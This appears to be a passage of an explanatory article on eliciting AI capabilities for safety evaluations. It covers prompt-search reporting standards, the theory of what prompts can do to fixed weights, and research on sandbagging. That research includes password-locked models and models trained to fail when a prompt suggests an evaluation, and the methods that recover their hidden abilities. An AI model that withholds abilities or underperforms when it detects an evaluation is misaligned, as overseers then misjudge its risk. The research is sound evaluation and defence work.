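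The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a checklist that calls for a suitable baseline, a pilot study and no leakage of test data into the elicitation. AISI tells researchers to try every prompting technique that might help, including step-by-step reasoning. Researchers also record failed attempts so that colleagues do not repeat them. AISI's public summary of the checklist does not mention automatic prompt search.

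AISI relates elicitation effort to the people who might misuse a model, since they differ in skill, expertise and computing power. A lone beginner might try a few prompts, while a well-funded group could run thousands of rollouts. But even beginners can benefit from a large search if someone publishes the best prompt it finds. METR also notes that the many users of a widely available model will try many approaches. Together they may search more thoroughly than any evaluator.

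At least one company has named automatic methods in its policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework that lists "leveraging prompt optimization" alongside fine-tuning, tools and multi-agent systems. The framework requires the elicitation effort to match the resources of the attackers it considers. The assessment gives it 75% on this criterion and recommends giving more detail about those resources.

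OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports testing "a variety of elicitation methods, including scaffolding and prompting where relevant". It describes the results as a lower bound that better prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs might exceed. This general statement does not specify how many prompts OpenAI tried or whether it used an automatic search.

On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra gave 38 correct answers, refused 16 times and made six errors. Its score of 63.3% was below OpenAI's threshold of 80%, but counting the refusals as correct raised it to 90%. OpenAI calls such adjusted scores a "conservative upper bound". They are an upper bound on what Astra would score if it only stopped refusing, but a better prompt might also correct some of its errors.

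On another test, about faulty laboratory procedures, Astra's adjusted score was 45.4%, below the threshold of 54%. A prompt could conceivably close that gap, but this did not affect the decision. Astra scored above the thresholds on the other three tests in the group, and OpenAI applied the safeguards for its "High" risk level.

The low scores mattered more for the next level, "Critical". Astra fell below the thresholds on all four tests of advanced biological design, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical in biology. The closest result was a correlation of 0.528, against a threshold of 0.600. Whether that margin is wide enough depends partly on how much the score would have risen with further elicitation. OpenAI also ran several of these tests on a version of the model trained not to refuse, which reduced one source of error.

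Public documents therefore show that safety evaluators take elicitation seriously, but contain little evidence that evaluators routinely use automatic prompt search. Practical obstacles may explain this. A test with only sixty questions is too small to divide into training, validation and test sets. Other tests can take many hours. In one, Astra needed 29 hours to build a working attack on a web browser, so a search with 1,000 such rollouts would take 29,000 hours of running time. If a model refuses a task, using a version trained not to refuse is a more direct solution than searching for a prompt.

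Where a search is feasible, the source of its gain also has different implications for a model evaluation than for a leaderboard. If a strong optimiser model writes facts into the prompt that the task model lacks, the higher score overstates what the task model knows. The score may still be a fair measure of risk if an attacker could get the same facts from that optimiser model.

### What an evaluation should report

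Saying that an evaluation used prompt optimisation is not enough. *Frontier Lag* audits whether academic papers disclose their prompting strategy, but this yes-or-no check cannot detect a poor prompt, as its limitations section acknowledges. A paper could pass the check and still badly understate what the model can do because of how it worded the instructions or chose the examples.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a more detailed standard for reports on chemical and biological tests, written after consulting 23 experts. Developers should describe the elicitation in sufficient detail and report the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and results under alternative conditions. They should also state which scores would rule a dangerous capability in or out and what evidence would prove their conclusion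 wrong, which makes it harder to move a threshold after seeing the score.

For an optimised prompt, a reader also needs to know how the score grew with the amount of searching. A gain curve shows this by plotting the score of the best prompt found so far against the number of rollouts. The search should choose each prompt using validation questions, and the evaluator should decide in advance which points on the curve to measure with the test questions. Otherwise, picking the highest point would bring back selection bias.

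Suppose the danger threshold is 50%, and a model scores 38% with the default prompt, 42% after 100 rollouts and 46% after 1,000. If the trend continued, the score would reach the threshold at about 10,000 rollouts, which a determined group could run on a short task. A model that scored 46% after 100 rollouts and stayed there until 10,000 would be more reassuring. But a flat curve shows only that one method has stopped finding better prompts. Gao and colleagues saw no improvement from their searches on AIME until they trained on two well-chosen questions.

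The table sets out the main items and uses the HELM study as an example.

| Item | What to state | HELM study |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | The full text and its score | HELM's standard instruction, 60.5% on average |
| Method | The algorithm, the optimiser model and the information it received | BFRS and MIPROv2, with examples taken only from training data |
| Budget | Candidates, rollouts and cost for each model | 16 or 13 trials, under $10 per search |
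| Gain curve | Scores after different amounts of searching | Final scores only |
| Test split | The questions used for training, selection and testing | Separate test questions, at most 100 for validation |
| Repeats | The number of searches and the spread of their results | One search per method, model and benchmark |

Publishing the winning prompt normally makes a result easier to check, but a prompt that brings out a dangerous ability could also help people misuse the model. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive details of this kind to an independent body, such as a government safety institute, and including that body's statement in the public report.

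## What prompting can and cannot bring out of fixed weights

If a model still scores low after a thorough prompt search, it may lack the ability, or the search may have failed to find a prompt that elicits it. Telling which is the case requires some idea of what a prompt can do to a network with fixed weights.

### How a prompt acts on an attention layer

Most language models are transformers, which pass information between tokens through a calculation called attention. At each position, an attention head gives every token so far a positive score. It divides the scores by their sum to get attention weights, then outputs the weighted average of vectors called values, one for each token. A layer usually has several heads working in parallel.

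Suppose a head gives the tokens of a question the scores w₁, …, wₙ, with sum W, and their values are v₁, …, vₙ. The weights are aⱼ = wⱼ/W and the output is t = Σ aⱼvⱼ. Now put one extra vector in front of the question, with score w₀ and value v₀. It takes a share λ = w₀/(w₀ + W) of the attention, and each question token keeps

wⱼ/(w₀ + W) = (1 − λ)aⱼ.

The new output is therefore

(1 − λ)t + λv₀.

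The extra vector shrinks the head's original output and adds a multiple of a fixed vector. It cannot change the ratios of the head's attention among the question tokens. If two tokens had 75% and 25% of the attention and the extra vector takes half, they end up with 37.5% and 12.5%, which is still three to one. Training the weights could change that ratio to anything.

With several extra vectors, v₀ becomes a weighted average of their values, so the prompt can shift the output in more directions. The same algebra applies to ordinary prompt tokens, to soft prompts, and to prefixes, which are trained vectors inserted at every layer rather than only at the input.

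*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that this result holds only within one layer. The first layer's output feeds the second, so a prefix in the first layer can change how the second divides its attention. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes significantly changed the attention patterns of full language models, and that longer prefixes changed them more. Those prefixes still performed badly, so fixed attention patterns are probably not the main reason.

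### Selecting learned skills and learning new ones

Researchers tested the practical effect of this limit with small transformers trained on lists of ten digits. They compared training a prefix with training the weights. The table gives the percentage of lists the models got entirely right.

| Layers | Tasks learned in training | Target task | Trained prefix | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
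| 1 | Sort ascending | Sort descending | 0 | 85 |
| 1 | Sort ascending, sort descending, add 1, add 2 | Any one of the four | 90 to 98 | |
| 40 | The same four | Sort ascending, then add 1 | 93 | |
| 40 | The same four | Replace each digit with its number of occurrences | 1 | |

The first model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first. Sorting in descending order requires the opposite pattern, which a prefix cannot produce in a single layer.

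The second model was trained on a mix of four tasks, and nothing in the input showed which one applied. Without a prefix, it in effect guessed the task and scored about 25% on each. A prefix raised its score on whichever task the researchers chose. In the 40-layer model, a prefix also got the model to combine two learned skills to do a task it had never seen, but failed to get it to do the counting task. A suitable transformer with two layers and two heads can do that task perfectly, so it is not especially hard.

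The researchers concluded that a prefix can bring out or combine existing skills but cannot teach a completely new one. They also suggested that if prefix training fails, the model probably lacks a skill the task needs. The algebra supports this for the one-layer model, but it does not rule out a successful prefix in the 40-layer model that training may have missed. Large language models also learn far more skills than these toy models, so many apparently new tasks may be combinations of old ones.

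Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, explain a similar limit with Bayes' rule. They treat a trained model as a predictor that is unsure which task it faces, and a prompt as evidence:

P(task | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | task) × P(task).

Suppose a model starts with a probability of 25% for each of four tasks, and a prompt is 100 times as probable under one task as under each of the others. The prompt raises that task's probability to 100/103, or about 97%. But no prompt can raise the probability of a task if training set it to zero. Genewein and colleagues use this view of prompting to work out which target tasks have an optimal prompt and which require changing the weights.

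### Why some transformers can be prompted to do anything

Other theorems seem to contradict these limits. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) prove in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* that, with the right prefix, a single attention head can approximate any continuous function to any precision.

The formula for the new output shows how this is possible. With enough prefix vectors, λ can come close to 1, so the original output almost disappears and what remains is

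Σ bₖvₖ,

where bₖ is the share of attention that prefix vector k receives. These shares depend on the input, so the prefix can work as a lookup table. To compute squares, for example, it could store the numbers 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, with their squares as values. An input of 0.42 that gives 80% of its attention to 0.4 and 20% to 0.5 produces 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.178, close to the true value of 0.1764. More entries would give a more precise answer. The relative attention among the question tokens has not changed, but it no longer matters.

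Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove that soft prompts can make even a one-layer attention network with random weights approximate a wide class of smooth functions. The prompts do this by making the network average stored values. The network is never trained, so everything specific to the function comes from the prompt.

In *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove a comparable result for discrete prompts. They design one transformer that can compute anything a computer can, given the right prompt. The prompt is a program made of simple instructions, such as moving along a tape, writing a 0 or 1, or jumping to another instruction. The transformer carries out the program by writing down each step. The prompt cannot be a list of answers, because one finite prompt has to handle an unlimited number of inputs.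 It gives the method for a particular task, which the transformer can follow because its weights contain the general skill of following a program.

These theorems do not show that an ordinary trained model can be prompted to perform every possible task. Qiu and colleagues chose their transformer's weights to make this possible and assumed exact arithmetic. The prefix needed to approximate a function may be very long, and Petrov and colleagues bound the length needed for a given precision. According to *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), the number of layers must also grow in proportion to the length of the sequence.

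A discrete prompt has much less freedom than a trained vector. With a vocabulary of ten tokens, a one-token prompt can select at most ten different behaviours, but there are ten billion ways to assign one of ten answers to each of ten questions. Yu and colleagues prove more generally that for some sets of questions, no transformer with fixed weights can be made to produce every possible set of answers using discrete prompts of reasonable length.

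They also show that a prompt much shorter than the task seldom helps, while one much longer usually makes the model give the same answer to all questions that have the same length and last token. They advise keeping the prompt's length in proportion to the length of the answers.

### What short prompts can make a model output

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, measured how far a short prompt can control a trained model's next token. They call a token reachable from a given text if some prompt of at most k tokens, placed before the text, makes that token the most probable continuation. They searched for prompts of up to ten tokens for texts from Wikipedia, using GCG for the longer prompts.

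Prompt search on Falcon-7b, an open-weight model, found a prompt that made the text's actual next token the most probable one in 97% of cases. The success rate was 89% when the target was one of the 75 tokens that were most probable without the prompt, and 46% when the target was drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. Among the random targets that the search could reach, improbable tokens needed prompts about as short as probable ones did, and some of the least probable needed only four tokens or fewer.

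These results are evidence that a prompt can control the model's output, not that the model can do a task. The search was given the target and could write a separate prompt for each text. Falcon's vocabulary has about 65,000 tokens, so specifying one takes about 16 bits, while ten prompt tokens can carry up to 160, which is more than enough to encode the answer. Getting a model to output "7" after "3 + 4 =" in this way would not show that it can add. A single prompt that works on hundreds of new sums would be much better evidence.

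### Eliciting an ability or supplying it

A prompt elicits an ability if the weights already encode the necessary facts and methods, and supplies the ability if the prompt itself contains them. Many prompts do some of both, but the number of possible very short prompts limits how much one of them can supply.

Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 carry at most 10 × log₂ 50,000, or about 156 bits. Suppose a task has 1,000 yes/no questions with equally common answers, and a model's responses are unrelated to the correct answers. By the inequality that limits overfitting, the best of all ten-token prompts would probably score no more than about 74% on those questions. It would score about 50% on new questions. If a ten-token prompt scores 90% on new questions of this kind, much of that accuracy must come from the model itself.

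The one-word prompt "Absolutely", which worked so well for RoBERTa on film reviews, carries only about 16 bits. But a few bits can convey useful information, such as which answer is more common.

A longer prompt can teach a method. In *Code-to-Harness* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent wrote a 197-word prompt on how to find the lowest point of an unknown function with eight inputs, using only 20 evaluations. At a typical number of tokens per word, a prompt of that length could carry up to about 4,000 bits. The agent first practised by writing and testing search programs, then condensed its best program and its practice record into the prompt, which the researchers did not change afterwards.

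The text contains no facts about any particular function. Its advice is to test how each input affects the result, use those tests to predict a better point, and jump there "instead of taking timid steps". Over 30 new problems, it cut Gemini Flash's average regret (the difference between the lowest value found and the true minimum) by 48%, from 69.5 to 36.0.

It is less clear whether the text taught Flash this method or only prompted Flash to use it. Wu and colleagues also tried other texts on ten problems each. The table gives the average regret, so lower is better.

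| Text | Gemini Flash | Gemini Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 85.9 |
| Hand-written advice | 29.8 | 142.4 |
| The full 197 words | 32.9 | 56.3 |
| First half only | 25.3 | |
| One-sentence version | 28.0 | |

On Flash, one sentence worked about as well as the full text, so the method was probably already in Flash's weights and the prompt only had to trigger it. Without the text, Flash's regret was still 54.3 even with unlimited reasoning, so the text did more than lengthen its reasoning. Longer reasoning may account for most of what RLPE's prompts did.

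Flash-Lite, the smaller model, did much worse with the hand-written advice and better with the full text, which suggests that it needed more careful guidance. But when it could also run code and reason without limit, it averaged 29.0 without the text and 31.5 with it, so it apparently found a good strategy by itself.

The main result also comes from the family of bowl-shaped functions the agent had practised on. On three other kinds of function, the text lowered Flash's regret by 19% to 45%, but only one reduction was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

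Asking the task model to write its own advice, without seeing any questions or feedback, is a simple way to test whether an optimised prompt supplies a new method or draws on what the weights already contain. If the model's own advice works as well as the optimised prompt, the weights already contained the necessary guidance. If only another model's advice works, the prompt may have supplied the method, but the task model may also just be bad at writing instructions.

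### Changing the weights

Training the weights removes the limit on attention. In the digit experiments, the researchers compared two ways of adapting a four-layer model to the counting task, each training the same number of parameters. A prefix of 12 vectors scored 0%, while a small update to weights outside the attention heads scored 92%.

This success alone does not show that the original model could count, because fine-tuning, like prompting, can either elicit an ability or supply one. The amount of training helps distinguish the two. If a handful of examples restores a high score on a broad exam, the model can hardly have learned the subject from them, but it may have done so if it needed thousands.

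Fine-tuning can also fall short of a model's best performance. In one comparison, prompts found by GEPA beat weight training with GRPO on five of six tasks, so a poor training run can understate what a model can do, as a poor prompt can.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives models new reasoning abilities or makes them use existing ones more reliably. One test is to sample many answers before training. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

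1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises that rate to 90%, it has made a rare success reliable. If the original model never succeeds in a huge number of attempts, it is more plausible that reinforcement learning added a new ability.

The two explanations can still be hard to tell apart on long tasks. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right half the time, it completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it completes the task about 60% of the time. Each step has become more reliable, but someone who looked only at whole tasks might conclude that the model had gained a new ability.

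Reinforcement learning also needs some successes to reinforce, because if every attempt fails, every reward is zero. Jiang, Marangola and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Driven Exploration*, used new prompts to get around this problem in a model that controls a robot arm. When told to "close the microwave", the arm failed in every observed attempt. It picked up a nearby mug, moved it towards the microwave and stalled, much as it would in a similar task from its training.

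A second model watched the arm's failed attempts to close a microwave door and suggested other instructions. With "push on the microwave door until it shuts", the arm sometimes succeeded, although the weights of the model controlling it had not changed. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on these attempts, gradually returning to the original instruction, and reached almost perfect success during training. Reinforcement learning with only random variation in the arm's movements improved later and levelled off at a lower success rate.

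In this case the frozen model could already do something that its default score of zero did not reveal, and training made it reliable. But a robot closing a door is only indirect evidence about reasoning in language models. The arm may also have learned new movements as its success rose from occasional to near-perfect. Jiang and colleagues report that their method also speeds up learning on difficult coding tasks, but faster learning does not show how much of the final ability the model had at the start.

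### Abilities that a model withholds

A model can respond to prompts normally and have an ability, yet not show it in an evaluation. Researchers call this sandbagging when the model underperforms strategically. They study it by training models to hide a known skill. For example, a password-locked model answers correctly only if the prompt contains a certain password.

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, summarize an earlier benchmark of models with hidden abilities. Prompting and fine-tuning could both recover these abilities, but only fine-tuning worked on code-writing tasks. Adding a vector to the models' internal activations did not work.

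Le and colleagues compared a model's activations with and without the password, then set part of the locked model's activations to the value they have when the password is present. On multiple-choice science questions, this recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked scores in 11 models, about as much as fine-tuning did. The method did not train the weights, and two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the right direction in the activations. So few examples cannot have taught the models science, which is strong evidence that the knowledge was already there.

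The lock worked like a threshold. In one model, accuracy stayed low until the activations were about 60% of the way to their unlocked value, and then it rose sharply. If prompts act on such a lock in a similar way, a search would get no reward for a prompt that moves the activations halfway, and so no signal that it was getting closer.

In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (November 2026), Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues examined four models instructed to answer wrongly. They grouped attention heads whose activity normally varies together. When the models underperformed, the connections within these groups weakened. Switching off the heads that had lost the most connections recovered more of the hidden performance than switching off random heads did on average, and lowered accuracy under honest instructions by at most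 1.25 percentage points. The size of the recovery varied between models.

Artificial locks may be easier to open than natural ones. Researchers who build a lock know which skill it hides and can observe the same model with the lock open, a comparison both studies depend on. If a model fails to show an ability for reasons that nobody designed, there may be no password and no honest behaviour to copy. The cause may also vary from task to task, whereas training a password lock creates one consistent switch.

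Le and colleagues' intervention also worked on models that had learned through reinforcement learning to fail when the prompt suggested an evaluation. This case is closer to a natural one, although the researchers could still remove the suggestion and see the model succeed. But the direction that worked on one kind of lock did not work on others, and the intervention failed on models with a defence called circuit breaking, which disrupts the activations again at every step.

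Even when a model has no known lock, an evaluator can vary how the instructions describe a task. Suppose a model completes 50% of a set of coding tasks when the instructions give one purpose for the work, but only 30% of matched tasks when they give another. An evaluator who used only the second description would have no obvious sign that the score was too low. Comparing several descriptions can reveal such a gap, but it does not show how well the model would do if it withheld nothing, because there is no known unlocked score as there is for a password-locked model.

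### What a failed search shows

A failed search is evidence against a good prompt only to the extent that the search would have found one. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that some prompt in the allowed class would raise the score by ten points. Let d be the probability that the search would find such a prompt if one existed. After the search fails, the probability that one exists is

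(1 − d) / (2 − d).

If d is 90%, the probability falls from 50% to 9%. If d is 30%, it falls only to 41%.

The evaluator can estimate d by running the same search on tasks where a good prompt is known to exist, or on models with a known hidden skill. The estimate is rough, because the real prompt may be harder to find than the planted ones. In an extreme case, a skill could be locked behind an exact ten-token password. A good prompt would then exist, but a search that got no reward for near misses would have to find one string among about 10⁴⁷.

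On AIME, the standard searches missed the seven-point gain that Gao and colleagues got by training on two well-chosen questions.

Theory also cannot yet rule out that a search missed a prompt that works. Bhargava and colleagues prove that k prompt tokens cannot produce some outputs of an attention layer, but their bound covers only a single layer of a model. The bound also loosens in proportion to k, so longer prompts may reach those outputs.

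Even if no prompt can elicit an ability, the weights may still contain it, so an evaluator with access to them should also try fine-tuning the model on a few examples. If the ability then appears, the prompt search missed something the model could nearly do already. If careful fine-tuning fails too, there is much stronger evidence that the ability is absent, though a poor training set-up or a model that resists training could cause the same failure.

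Repeated sampling can put an upper limit on a model's success rate under one prompt. If a model fails 300 independent attempts at a task, its success rate under that prompt is probably below 1%, because a model with a 1% success rate would fail all 300 only about 5% of the time. Such a low rate may be reassuring if a user gets one attempt, but a rate of 0.5% would still give someone with 1,000 attempts about five successes.

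To report a failed prompt search defensibly, an evaluator has to say how large a gain the search could have detected. For example, they might write that 2,000 rollouts of GEPA produced no gain above four points on new questions, and that the same search had found planted ten-point gains in 18 of 20 trials. Readers can then judge how likely it is that a ten-point gain existed and the search missed it.
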